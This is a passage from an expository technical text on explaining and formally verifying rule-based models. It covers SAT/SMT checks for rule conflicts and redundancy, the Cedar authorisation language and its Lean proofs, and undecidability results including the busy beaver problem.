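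Networks are harder than decision diagrams on all four questions, which supports the usual intuition. Perceptrons are easier than decision diagrams on one question and harder on another. A perceptron is easy to explain because its features contribute independently. Suppose it gives 3 points for being a resident, 2 for being a student and 2 for having a child, and grants the benefit at 3 points or more. To explain the decision for an applicant with all three features, a program takes the features in order of weight until they total at least 3 points, so residence alone is enough. In a tree or a network, the importance of one feature can depend on the others, so no such ranking works in general.

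Counting is also easier for a perceptron than the table suggests. Barceló and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can approximate the count for a perceptron but, under standard assumptions, not for a multilayer network.

Deeper networks also seem to be harder to explain, though the evidence is weaker. Finding the smallest change that alters the decision is already NP-complete for networks with a few layers, so the usual complexity classes cannot distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues use a finer classification to show that the problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, if the weights don't have too many digits and an unproved assumption about that classification holds.

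### Models whose explanations are always short

An explanation with hundreds of features is not much use, even if an algorithm finds it quickly. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, therefore ask which models have a short explanation for every decision, whether or not it is easy to find. They call a model interpretable if, for some small number $k$, every decision has an abductive explanation with at most $k$ features. Contrastive explanations are then short too, because a decision can be reversed by choosing an input with the opposite outcome and copying the values of the at most $k$ features that guarantee that outcome.

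Short contrastive explanations do not guarantee a short abductive one. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an even number of its features are present. Changing any one feature reverses the answer, so every contrastive explanation has a single feature. But the answer is not determined until every feature is known, so the only abductive explanation is the complete input.

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a decision set whose rules all grant and whose default is to refuse. Cooper and colleagues show that a model is interpretable in their sense exactly when there are two decision sets with at most $k$ conditions per rule, one listing the grounds for granting and the other the grounds for refusing. The office with ten pairs of documents shows why both sets are necessary. Two documents are enough to explain any grant, but explaining why an applicant with one document from each pair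 was refused requires citing all ten missing documents.

Cooper and colleagues prove that such a model, if it exists, needs at most $k^k$ granting rules and $k^k$ refusing rules, however many features there are. For $k = 3$, that is 27 rules of each kind, so 54 explanations cover every decision the model could make. An office that published both sets could explain any decision by citing one rule.

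Among common models, only decision trees of limited depth guarantee a short explanation for every decision. If a tree tests at most $k$ features before reaching a decision, those features are enough to explain it. Other models can allow even shorter explanations. When a panel of five decides by majority, any three matching votes explain the decision, but a decision tree for the same rule may have to check all five.

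To find such models in practice, Cooper and colleagues designed nested $k$-DNFs. The conditions stand in a grid with $k$ rows and $k$ columns. Each rule may take conditions from several rows, but it has to start at the left end of each row without skipping any, and can take no more than $k$ in total. For $k = 2$, the grid might be:

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | student | resident |
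| Row 2 | has a child | employed |

The possible rules include "student and resident", "has a child and employed" and "student and has a child". "Resident and employed" is not allowed, because it skips the first condition in both rows.

The grid keeps explanations of refusals short. An explanation must name missing conditions that together block every rule, but it needs at most one from each row, and so at most $k$ in total. This is because any rule that uses a condition also uses those to its left in the same row, so the leftmost missing condition blocks every rule that the others in its row would block. With the three rules above, "not a student and no child" explains a refusal, and so does "not a resident and no child".

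In tests on eleven datasets, nested $k$-DNFs were roughly as accurate as trees of depth $k$, although trees did much better on some datasets when $k$ was 5 or 6.

### Does the worst case matter?

One objection to this research is that computational complexity is a poor measure of how hard a model is for people to understand. Barceló and colleagues accept that their measure is not a definitive account of interpretability. Some questions are easy for a computer but hard for people, and others are the reverse. For a perceptron that takes the majority of 999 features, a computer finds a smallest explanation at once, but that explanation contains 500 features. In the alien meal experiments, people made more mistakes on what-if questions than on predictions, even though a computer can answer a what-if question by running the rules twice.

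The results also matter little for models with only a few features, because a program can check every input. Hardness becomes a concern with dozens of features and many interacting rules.

Even then, solvers often work well. To explain a grant, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give a SAT solver the applicant's features and the requirement that no granting rule fires. These contradict each other. The program then looks for an irreducible set of features that still causes the contradiction, which is called an abductive explanation. They tested this method on 360 decision lists that a standard learning program produced from 72 datasets. The lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules, and the largest formula had almost four million clauses.

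On a laptop, the program found every irreducible explanation of both kinds for every case in the data, within a limit of 30 minutes per list. One dataset had 72,838 abductive explanations, which means the program found at least 40 a second. The lists all came from one learning program, and someone could construct a list that is too hard for the solver. But an office with an ordinary list of this size has little reason to worry about the worst case, unless it must guarantee an explanation by a deadline for any rules a customer supplies.

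The length of an explanation may be the greater problem for people. Most cases had only one abductive explanation, but for some lists it averaged as many as 15.8 features. Contrastive explanations never averaged more than 2.8 features. An applicant would probably find it easier to read about three features that could change the decision than sixteen that guarantee it, but Ignatiev and Marques-Silva did not test their explanations on people.

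## What can be proved about a rule set, and how?

A solver that can explain one refusal can also check a rule set for every possible applicant at once. An official who reads the rules and finds no fault may have missed one, as people often did in the robot experiments. If a solver proves that a given kind of fault does not exist, the proof covers every input. The engineer has to describe each kind of fault precisely enough for the solver to search for it.

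### The standard checks

Suppose a bank has two rules:

- Age rule: if the applicant is under 25, refuse.
- Income rule: if the applicant's income is over 50,000, accept.

To look for a conflict, an engineer asks the solver for an applicant who meets the conditions of both rules:

$$\text{age} < 25 \;\wedge\; \text{income} > 50{,}000$$

The solver might return a 24-year-old applicant who earns 60,000. The bank then has to decide which rule takes precedence. If it restricts the income rule to applicants aged 25 or over, the formula requires an age that is both under 25 and at least 25. No applicant can satisfy it, so the rules no longer conflict.

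The rules also leave a gap. A solver search for an applicant who meets the conditions of neither rule might return a 30-year-old who earns 40,000. A default outcome would cover this person, but the bank should check that the default is the outcome it wants.

The table gives the formulas for these and other checks. $L_i$ stands for the conditions of rule $i$, and $B$ for background knowledge, which is what the engineer knows to be true of every possible input, such as that nobody aged 20 is over 30. The formulas for conflicts, gaps and redundancy follow *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025).

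| Check | Formula for the solver | What a solution means |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between rules $i$ and $j$, which have different outcomes | $B \wedge L_i \wedge L_j$ | An input on which they disagree |
| Gap | $B \wedge \neg L_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg L_n$ | An input that no rule covers |
| Redundant rule $i$ | $B \wedge L_i \wedge \neg L_j$ for every other rule $j$ with the same outcome | The rule is needed |
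| Redundant condition $c$ in rule $i$ | The same, but with $c$ reversed in $L_i$ | The condition is needed |
| Equivalence of versions $M$ and $N$ | $B \wedge M(x) \neq N(x)$ | An input that they treat differently |
| Safety property $P$ | $B \wedge \text{rules} \wedge \neg P$ | An input that violates the property |

If the bank adds "if the applicant is under 18, refuse", the solver looks for someone who is under 18 but not under 25. There is no such person, so the new rule is redundant. It changes no decision today, but it could mislead a later editor, who might lower the original age limit from 25 to 16 and find that the bank still refuses 17-year-olds.

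A condition can be redundant because the rest of its rule implies it, as "under 25" is in "under 18 and under 25". It can also be redundant because other rules cover the cases it excludes, as "without children" is in a rule for students when another rule already covers everyone with a child.

Engineers have to remove redundant parts one at a time and check again after each removal. If a rule set contains the same rule twice, each copy is redundant, but removing both may change decisions. If the engine resolves conflicts between rules by vote, removing even one copy can change the result.

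A safety property for the bank might be that it never lends to anyone under 18. With the original rules, whether this holds depends on how the engine resolves conflicts, because a 17-year-old who earns 60,000 meets both sets of conditions. With the corrected income rule, the solver finds no violation, so the property holds.

Conflicts usually take little computation to find because each check involves only two rules. A gap check has to consider all the rules together. For yes-or-no features, it amounts to deciding whether a set of granting rules covers every possible case, which is the same coNP-complete problem that makes decision sets hard to explain.

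### Rules that change the state

Because production rules overwrite the current state, we also have to ask whether the process always stops (termination) and whether the result is the same regardless of the order in which the rules fire (confluence).

These two rules fail to terminate:

- Floor rule: if the payment is below 100, set it to 150.
- Cap rule: if the payment is above 120, set it to 90.

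A payment of 90 becomes 150, then 90 again, and so on forever. Either rule alone would fire at most once.

To prove termination, engineers usually look for a quantity that falls every time a rule fires and cannot fall indefinitely. In the R1 example, each of the three module rules placed one module, so the number of unplaced modules fell by one with each firing and the process had to stop. No such quantity exists for the floor and cap rules, because they return the payment to its starting value. When the number of states is unlimited, no method can determine for every rule set whether it terminates.

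The next two rules terminate but are not confluent:

- Deduction rule: if a deduction is due, subtract 20 from the payment and mark the deduction as made.
- Bonus rule: if a bonus is due, double the payment and mark the bonus as paid.

Applying the deduction and then the bonus to a payment of 100 gives 160, but applying the bonus first gives 180, so two claimants with identical records could receive different amounts.

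If a system terminates, an engineer can prove confluence by checking two rules at a time. Wherever both can fire, the engineer applies each one separately and checks that the two resulting states can still lead to a common state. By Newman's lemma, this guarantees that each starting state has a single final result, whatever order the rules fire in. The result may still be wrong, since a rule that reduces every payment to zero is also confluent.

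Datalog has both properties automatically, because its rules only add facts and can add only finitely many.

### Faults in learned rules

Siala and colleagues ran the checks for conflicts and redundancy on rules that widely used programs had learned from data, with a limit of one hour per model. Orange, a data-mining toolkit, produced 127 decision sets averaging 175 rules, and Boomer, a program that learns rules for classification, produced 180 averaging 97. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, about 50 per cent conflicted in Orange's decision sets and 99 per cent in Boomer's. These averages exclude the 12 Orange sets and 16 Boomer sets that exceeded the time limit.

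Such figures are less surprising given how short the rules are. Orange's longest rules had about three conditions on average. Two short rules often test different features, so both can apply to the same case, as with age and income in the bank example.

The percentages include conflicts on any possible input, however unlikely. The background knowledge in the experiments only kept the values of each feature consistent, for example by ruling out a length that is both 17 and over 30. It could not rule out implausible combinations of different features, such as a young child with a mortgage. The results therefore don't show how many real cases meet the conditions of two conflicting rules.

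The overlap between Boomer's rules is deliberate, as Siala and colleagues acknowledge. The program uses boosting, which adds rules one after another to correct the errors of those already learned and then combines their scores, so no single rule explains a decision. A correction has to apply to the same cases as the rule it corrects, so the method relies on overlap for its accuracy. Boomer's rule sets also had an average of 49 different outputs, so many of the "conflicts" were probably between two scores that favoured the same decision. Boomer averaged 95 per cent accuracy on test data, against 71 per cent for Orange, but the programs used different datasets, so this comparison does not show how much the overlap helped.

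Decision trees cannot have conflicts, because each input follows one path, but many contained redundant conditions. The table covers the trees that the researchers finished checking within an hour. Classification trees predict a category, and regression trees predict a number.

| Learning program and task | Trees checked | Trees with a condition implied by the rest of its path | Trees with a condition made unnecessary by other paths |
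|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, classification | 175 | 123 | 175 |
| Interpretable AI, classification | 177 | 82 | 135 |
| scikit-learn, regression | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Interpretable AI, regression | 28 | 25 | 2 |

If a path tests for "over 30" and later for "over 40", a reader can see that the later test is enough, so this kind of redundancy is fairly harmless. A condition made unnecessary by other paths is harder to notice, because the reader has to compare whole branches. In scikit-learn's classification trees, an average of 33 per cent of conditions were redundant in this second way. The figure was 10 per cent for the affected trees from Interpretable AI, whose program searches for the best possible tree instead of choosing one test at a time. Regression trees rarely had this problem, because two paths seldom predict exactly the same number.

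Redundant conditions were rare in the decision sets, although 16 of Orange's sets and 42 of Boomer's contained at least one redundant rule.

The researchers also tested Anchors, a program that explains any model's individual decisions by producing a rule for each. Across three datasets and four types of model, between 0.25 and 9.4 per cent of the pairs of rules with different predictions conflicted. For a neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, 597 rules contained 3,212 conflicting pairs. Someone who fits both rules in a pair could reasonably expect either prediction.

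### When the rule that fired is the explanation

Siala and colleagues also prove that conflicts and redundancy prevent people from reading an explanation directly from a decision set. If it has no conflicts or redundant conditions, and each condition fixes the value of one feature, then the conditions of the rule that fired are an irreducible abductive explanation.

Anyone who meets the rule's conditions triggers it, and no rule with a different outcome can apply, so the conditions guarantee the decision. Every condition is needed for that guarantee. If one could be dropped without losing it, the cases that condition excludes would get the same outcome anyway, which would make the condition redundant, and the rule has no redundant conditions.

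For this to work, the redundancy check has to take the default into account. Consider this decision set:

- Grant if resident and has a child.
- Refuse if not resident and has no child.
- By default, refuse.

The refusing rule applies to applicants who are not residents and have no child. The default also refuses nonresidents with children, so every nonresident is refused and the rule's condition about children is unnecessary. A check that ignores the default will miss this redundancy, because no written rule refuses nonresidents with children. The office could delete the refusing rule without changing any decision, but all refusals would then come from the default, which has no conditions to cite.

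Removing conflicts can also make rules longer. After the bank corrected its income rule, it had to give two reasons for accepting someone, age and income, instead of one.

### Cedar, a language designed for analysis

Designers can restrict a rule language so that a solver can always check the rules written in it. Amazon did this with Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation (deciding who may do what in an application). Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe its design in *Cedar*.

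Rules in Cedar are called policies, and each one either permits or forbids certain requests. The engine allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. This settles conflicts and gaps in advance, because prohibitions override permissions and the engine denies any request that no policy permits.

Cedar has no side effects, so a policy cannot change data that another policy uses. It has no general loops, so every evaluation ends. Policy writers cannot define their own recursive relations, such as "ancestor", but they get one built-in hierarchy, in which users can belong to teams and teams to larger teams. Rego, a rival language based on Datalog, allows recursive rules. Whether two Datalog programs agree on all possible data is undecidable, so Cutler and colleagues expect that a similar analysis tool for Rego would be difficult to build.

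A program analyses policies by translating them into a formula for an SMT solver. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives the example of a learning website that lets anyone take a course if it is in the computer science category and its level is 100. To check whether this policy ever allows anything, the program has the solver search for a course that meets both conditions. It finds one, and the program turns the result into a concrete request, such as Alice taking "Lean 101".

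The hierarchy makes the translation harder. Suppose a policy applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. This can never happen, but a solver without information about hierarchies could construct two such teams and raise a false alarm. A constraint that no team can belong to itself, directly or indirectly, would make the problem undecidable if it covered every possible team, and the solver might never finish. Cedar's translator adds the constraint only for the teams and other items that the policies can refer to, which is enough because the decision cannot depend on any others.

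AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows what an equivalence check can catch. In a photo-sharing application, one long policy let people view photos they owned, as well as any image file that was not private. A developer might split it into three:

- Permit owners to view their photos.
- Permit anyone to view image files.
- Forbid anyone to view private photos.

The analysis showed that the new version allowed less than the old one, although the two look the same. Prohibitions override permissions in Cedar, so owners could no longer see their own private photos. Moving the exception into the policy on image files, as "unless the photo is private", made the two versions equivalent.

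Such checks are fast. When Cutler and colleagues rewrote the policies of three sample applications, translating and solving an equivalence question took 75 milliseconds on average. Torlak ran a wider set of checks on eight sample applications and found possible mistakes in three. The typical question took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. These applications had no more than 15 policies each. A tool that compares every pair of policies would need far more questions for a company with thousands of them.

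Amazon also proved properties of the engine itself using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, list seven:

- If any "forbid" policy applies, the engine denies the request.
- If no "permit" policy applies, the engine denies the request.
- If the engine allows a request, some "permit" policy applied.
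- The order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference.
- Skipping policies that are irrelevant to a request does not change the decision.
- A policy that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a user with a number.
- Every evaluation ends.

These proofs hold for every set of policies that anyone could write in Cedar, but they are about a 1,673-line model of the engine rather than the production version, which has 15,693 lines of Rust. To check whether the two agree, the developers give both millions of random inputs and compare the answers. Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs, including one that could have made the validator run forever, and testing uncovered 21 more. Some of those 21 were in parts that the model did not cover, such as the code that reads a policy's text.

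Torlak extended the proofs to the analysis tools. For five kinds of check, including equivalence, proofs checked in Lean show that the tool never misses a violation or raises a false alarm, as long as the solver is correct. Building the framework took about 660 hours, three quarters of them spent on proofs. Writing and proving all five checks then took one working day.

Other organisations have started to adopt Cedar. In January, InfoQ (2026) reported that Cedar had joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's sandbox for young open-source projects, and named Cloudflare and MongoDB among its users. In November, NVIDIA chose Cedar for OpenShell, its software for confining AI agents. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable comparison of policies as one of the reasons.

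### Solvers, tests and doctors

Many rules concern a series of events instead of a single request. A clinic might require that a recorded need for housing stay on a patient's file until somebody deals with it. To check such a rule, an engineer gives the solver separate variables for the state after each visit and formulas for what a visit can change. The solver can then look for a violation within, say, ten visits. To cover longer series, it also has to prove that if the rule has held so far, it will still hold after the next visit.

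*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint from June, compares this approach with other ways of finding faults. It introduces CIV-Bench, a collection of 832 clinical rule sets and state machines, each paired with a safety property, such as never recommending two drugs that are dangerous together. In 612 items, the rules violate the property. The researchers gave every item to an SMT solver, two language models and a program that tried 1,000 random inputs or series of events.

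| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver | 612 | 0 | 0.003 s |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 602 | 11 | 30.2 s |
| Random tests | 569 | 0 | 0.004 s |

Random tests found every violation that required up to four conditions or visits to coincide, but only 36 per cent of those that required twelve. If a fault appears only when twelve yes-or-no conditions all have particular values, a random input has a 1 in 4,096 chance of revealing it, so 1,000 random inputs will miss it 78 per cent of the time.

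Three doctors also judged 30 of the items. They found 16 of 20 violations by majority vote, but only one of the four that required six conditions to coincide.

GPT-5.5 did as well as the solver but took about 2,000 times as long. When the solver finds no violation, it has also proved that no input causes one. GPT-5.5 found all 612 violations, but that result is consistent with it missing up to 0.6 per cent of similar ones.

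The solver's perfect score is good evidence that the researchers translated the rules correctly, but it doesn't show how well solvers cope with rule sets too large to enumerate. The researchers built the items so that a solver could decide them, and they established the right answers by going through all the inputs or reachable states one by one. An office with rules this small could do the same without a solver.

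The study also used weak versions of the other methods. It drew test cases at random, whereas good testers choose awkward ones on purpose. The panel had only three doctors, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (Fleiss's kappa of 0.22, where 1 is complete agreement). The rule sets were artificial, and one of the researchers, a physician, wrote the safety properties.

In the study's favour, the researchers fixed their protocol in advance and reported plainly that GPT-5.5 had matched the solver, although they had predicted that the solver would find more violations than the language models. They work for Waymark, a provider of health and social care, but they released their code and data, so outsiders can rerun the experiments.

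The researchers also tried the method on three published medical guidelines. Under one, pregnant patients need urgent treatment if their upper blood pressure reading is at least 160 or their lower one is at least 110. The solver proved that a faithful version of the rule treats every such patient. When they changed "or" to "and", the solver found a patient with one severe reading who would go untreated. This is a realistic mistake, and a doctor can easily recognise it from the example patient.

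### What a proof assumes

A proof shows that rules meet a specification, so if the specification is wrong, the proof is of little use. The equivalence check on the photo policies showed that the corrected version allowed exactly what the original did. If the original exposed photos it should have hidden, the corrected version does too. People often misjudge specifications, and they may not agree on what they want. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed), Cook, who leads Amazon's work in this area, says that complex rules and laws often contain subtle contradictions. These can go unnoticed until people try to agree on what the rules mean.

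Background knowledge can be wrong too. If an engineer tells the solver that nobody under 25 earns more than 50,000, it will report no conflict between the bank's original rules, but the rules will still conflict when a 24-year-old who earns more than that applies for a loan. If the background knowledge contradicts itself, no applicant can satisfy it, so the solver will report no conflicts, gaps or violations, whatever the rules are.

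The engine's decisions also depend on the data it receives. If a company forgets to remove a former employee from a team, Cedar will apply its policies correctly and let that person in. Missing data can be worse. When a policy refers to an attribute that a record lacks, the resulting error makes Cedar ignore the policy, so the engine may allow a request that a "forbid" policy should have blocked. The validator catches such mistakes in advance, but it is optional, and its guarantee holds only if the data have the declared format.

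Some systems translate their input from ordinary language, which adds another unproved step. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) describes an AWS service in which language models translate text into logic and a solver then checks the result. The solver's proof covers the check but not the translation. To reduce translation errors, the service compares several translations and reports an ambiguity if they disagree.

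Finally, the software has to work as the proof assumes. Cedar's users rely on tests to show that the Rust engine matches the Lean model, and on the SMT solver and Lean being correct. CIV-Bench reports a fault of this kind in its own verifier. For a while, the verifier reported that the property held when the solver ran out of time, although a timeout leaves the question open. The fault was noticed because there were independent answers to compare with, which an office checking its own rules will usually not have.

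## Can a handful of rules be impossible to analyse?

When a solver runs out of time on a set of rules, more time or a better method may still settle the question. But for some kinds of rule system, no algorithm can answer the question for every system of that kind. Having only a few rules does not prevent this. Nobody has been able to prove whether one system of eleven rules ever stops, and in some languages a single rule is enough to make the general question undecidable. These systems all have unlimited memory.

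### A rule table with unlimited memory

A Turing machine is a table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) compares the machine to a person calculating on paper. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and reads one square of the tape at a time. Each rule covers one combination of state and symbol, and gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. If the table has no rule for the current combination, the machine halts.

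This machine has two states, A and B, and three rules:

- In state A, reading 0: write 1, move right, go to state B.
- In state A, reading 1: write 1, move left, go to state B.
- In state B, reading 0: write 1, move left, go to state A.

It starts in state A on a tape of zeros and runs as follows.

| Step | State | Reads | Action | Ones on the tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | Write 1, move right | 1 |
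| 2 | B | 0 | Write 1, move left | 2 |
| 3 | A | 1 | Write 1, move left | 2 |
| 4 | B | 0 | Write 1, move left | 3 |
| 5 | A | 0 | Write 1, move right | 4 |
| 6 | B | 1 | No rule, so halt | 4 |

With enough states, a Turing machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

### Why no algorithm decides halting

Suppose a program could always tell whether a given machine halts on a given input. We could then build a machine D that takes the description of any machine and uses the program to find out whether that machine halts when given its own description. D loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When given its own description, D would therefore halt if it loops forever and loop forever if it halts. This is a contradiction, so the program cannot exist. No program can decide halting for all machines that start on a blank tape either, because a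 machine can use extra states to write its input first.

The proof rules out a single method that works for all machines, but people may still be able to prove whether a particular machine halts. The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how much they can prove about small machines. The problem is to find $S(n)$, the largest number of steps that any halting machine with $n$ states and two symbols takes from a blank tape. The machine above takes six steps, the most possible with two states, so $S(2) = 6$.

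No algorithm can compute $S(n)$ for every $n$. If one could, we could decide whether any machine halts by running it for $S(n)$ steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop. But each size has only finitely many tables, so people can try to find the values one at a time.

### Settling every machine with five states

The Busy Beaver values for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the value for four states, predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the longest run. An online collaboration called bbchallenge released a proof in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

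A five-state table has ten entries, with 21 options for each, including leaving it empty, which makes almost 17 trillion tables. The proof avoids most of them by filling in an entry only when a machine reaches it. It starts with an empty table, tries each possible rule for the first entry, and runs each resulting machine until the machine reaches another empty entry. It then does the same for that entry, and so on. Entries that a machine never reaches don't affect what it does, so their contents don't matter. The proof also skips tables that differ only in the names of their states, which leaves 181,385,789 machines.

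| How the proof settled them | Machines |
|---|---|
| Running the machine and looking for a loop | 175,373,810 |
| Tracking short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 |
| Three other general methods | 6,617 |
| Running long-lived machines until they halted | 183 |
| Reducing the machine to one already settled | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

The search for loops settled 97 per cent of the machines. It has three steps:

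1. Run the machine for a set number of steps, recording the state, the symbol and the position each time. If the machine halts, stop there.
2. Look for a sequence of states and symbols that occurs twice in a row at the end of the record.
3. Compare the machine's position at the start of each occurrence. If the positions are the same, the machine will repeat the sequence forever. It will also do so if both positions were the furthest right it had been so far, or both the furthest left.

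In one example from Blanchard and colleagues, the machine takes 13 steps and then a sequence of eight more, starting from the rightmost square it has visited. It then repeats the same eight states and symbols, starting two squares further right, at what is now the rightmost visited square. Everything beyond that square is blank. Any other square the machine reads in a new round is one it visited in the previous round and left with the same symbol in the corresponding place. Every later round must therefore be the same, each starting two squares further right than the last.

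Many of the other machines build a growing pattern that never repeats so neatly. For these, the proof tracks only a small window of the tape. Suppose the window shows 011 on the left, state B reading 0, and 100 on the right. If the rule is "write 1, move right, go to state C", the new window has 111 on the left, state C reading 1, and 00 followed by an unknown symbol on the right. The program finds every three-symbol group it has already recorded on the right that begins with 00, and adds a window for each to its list. With three symbols on each side there are only 640 possible windows, so the list eventually stops growing. If the table has a rule for every window on the list, the machine never halts. If a rule is missing, the result is inconclusive, because the real machine may never get to that window.

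The 13 machines that needed individual proofs have at most nine rules each. One of them, Skelet #1, starts looping only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps, and each pass through the loop takes more than eight billion steps. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. Rules that a person can read in a minute can therefore be very hard to analyse.

Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the entire argument, including the list of machines. Brady's proof for four states had depended partly on long printouts of the hardest machines, which he examined until he was satisfied that none would stop. To trust the five-state result, a reader has to trust Coq and check a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions.

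### Antihydra and the machines with six states

A sixth state adds only two entries to the table, but some six-state machines run for far longer before halting. In 2025 a bbchallenge member called mxdys found one whose running time Aaronson described in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* using two towers of twos, where each two is the exponent of the one below. The first tower has 65,536 twos, and its value is the number of twos in the second. The machine takes more steps than the value of the second tower. Shawn Ligocki, another bbchallenge member, explained in a comment how so few rules can do this. Repeated addition gives multiplication, repeated multiplication gives exponentiation, and each further loop produces a faster-growing operation.

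Nobody could find out that such a machine halts by running it one step at a time. The opposite problem, proving that a machine never halts, can be just as difficult. Antihydra, a six-state machine with eleven rules, in effect repeats a simple calculation on whole numbers, starting from 8:

$$x \to \tfrac{3x}{2} \text{ if } x \text{ is even}, \qquad x \to \tfrac{3x-1}{2} \text{ if } x \text{ is odd}$$

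The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303. Antihydra halts if the count of odd numbers so far ever exceeds twice the count of even ones. This is the same as tracking a balance that starts at zero, rises by 2 for every even number and falls by 1 for every odd one, and halting if the balance drops below zero. After the ten numbers above, seven even and three odd, the balance is 11.

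If each number were odd or even with equal chance, like a coin flip, the balance would rise by half a point per number on average. The chance that it would ever fall one point below its current level would be about 0.618. Once the balance had passed a billion, the chance that it would ever drop below zero would be about 0.618 to the power of a billion. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever halts at roughly $10^{-224{,}394{,}395}$. But the sequence is not random, so a proof that Antihydra never halts would have to show that its odd and even numbers never depart far enough from this pattern to bring the balance below zero. Blanchard and colleagues expect this to be very hard because the rule resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem about halving even numbers and tripling odd ones.

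Antihydra is one of 608 six-state machines that remained undecided on 30 October 2026, according to the *BB(6)* page of BusyBeaverWiki, bbchallenge's wiki. This figure groups machines together if settling one would settle the others, and the full list has 1,303. BusyBeaverWiki's grouped count fell from 1,326 at the end of 2025 to 797 on 30 September 2026, then by another 189 in October.

AI systems have helped settle many of the most recent cases. Blanchard and colleagues still predict that nobody will ever prove the value for six states, but they hope their prediction will fail, as Brady's did.

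### Machines that the standard axioms cannot settle

A machine can also encode a famous problem. One 25-state machine checks each even number from 4 up and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, so it runs forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Another, with 744 states, halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Proving whether such a machine halts would settle the problem it encodes.

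Mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), but for some machines these axioms can prove neither that the machine halts nor that it runs forever. One such machine generates every possible proof in ZF, one after another, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But proving this in ZF would also prove that ZF is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. ZF also cannot prove that the machine halts, unless it proves something false.

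In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine whose behaviour cannot be settled in ZF. It had 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the record as 215 states, which Vladimir Reshetnikov reached on 21 October 2026. A 215-state machine has at most 430 rules, fewer than R1 had after its 1980 rewrite. The smallest machine designed specifically to be unsettled by Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, has 372 states. Those axioms are weaker than ZF, so they cannot settle the behaviour of the 215-state machine either.

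theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes a report of a 192-state machine found with ChatGPT on 16 November. It halts only if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent, so it does not break the record for ZF.

Each machine's table determines every step it takes, and anyone who believes that ZF is consistent should expect the 215-state machine to run forever. People can prove this from stronger axioms, but they then have to trust those axioms. A verifier that searched only for proofs in ZF would never find an answer.

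### Systems with only one rule

Other rule languages fit more into each rule, so they become undecidable with fewer rules. A string rewriting rule replaces one piece of text with another wherever it occurs. Rewriting with the rule "ab → baa" always stops. Each time the rule fires, a "b" moves left past an "a", and the leftmost "b" can do this only until it has no "a" in front of it. The same then applies to the next "b", and so on. With one more letter, the rule "ab → bbaa" can run forever, because "aab" becomes "abbaa" and then "bbaabaa", which contains "aab" again.

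Yuri Matiyasevich and Géraud Sénizergues proved that no algorithm can tell, for every system of three string rewriting rules, whether it always stops. *String Rewriting Systems* (Kfoury, 2026) listed the same question for a single rule as still open in June.

Term rewriting rules contain variables and apply to nested expressions, as when "x × (y + z)" becomes "(x × y) + (x × z)". Zantema (1995) notes that termination is undecidable even for a single rule of this type. Similarly, Philippe Devienne, Patrick Lebègue and Jean-Christophe Routier proved in 1993 that, for Horn rules with function symbols, no algorithm can always tell whether backward chaining from a given question will end, even with a single recursive rule. Their proof uses calculations like Antihydra's, in which the next number depends on the remainder when the current one is divided.

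These results limit the number of rules but not their length. One long rule can contain the equivalent of a whole table, so it need not be as simple as "if a person is a student, that person has a low income".

Every run of a Datalog program ends, but whether two programs agree on all possible data is undecidable. To see why, imagine data that link points by arrows labelled "a" or "b", and these two rules:

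- If an "a" arrow leads from X to Y and a "b" arrow from Y to Z, then X matches Z.
- If an "a" arrow leads from W to X, X matches Y, and a "b" arrow leads from Y to Z, then W matches Z.

The program finds every path whose labels spell "ab", "aabb", "aaabbb" and so on. Its rules work like a grammar that generates those strings. Two programs of this type give the same answers on every database only if their grammars generate the same strings, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair of grammars. An engineer can run both programs on any one database and compare the answers, but however large the databases tested, the programs might still differ on a larger one.

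### What a limit on memory changes

If a system has a finite number of possible states and its rules determine each next step, an algorithm can always find out whether it stops. With $N$ possible states, a system that is still running after $N$ steps must have repeated a state, and since the same state always leads to the same next step, it will never stop. If several rules can fire at once, a program can map every state and every possible step between them, then look for a cycle. Both methods work for any number of rules.

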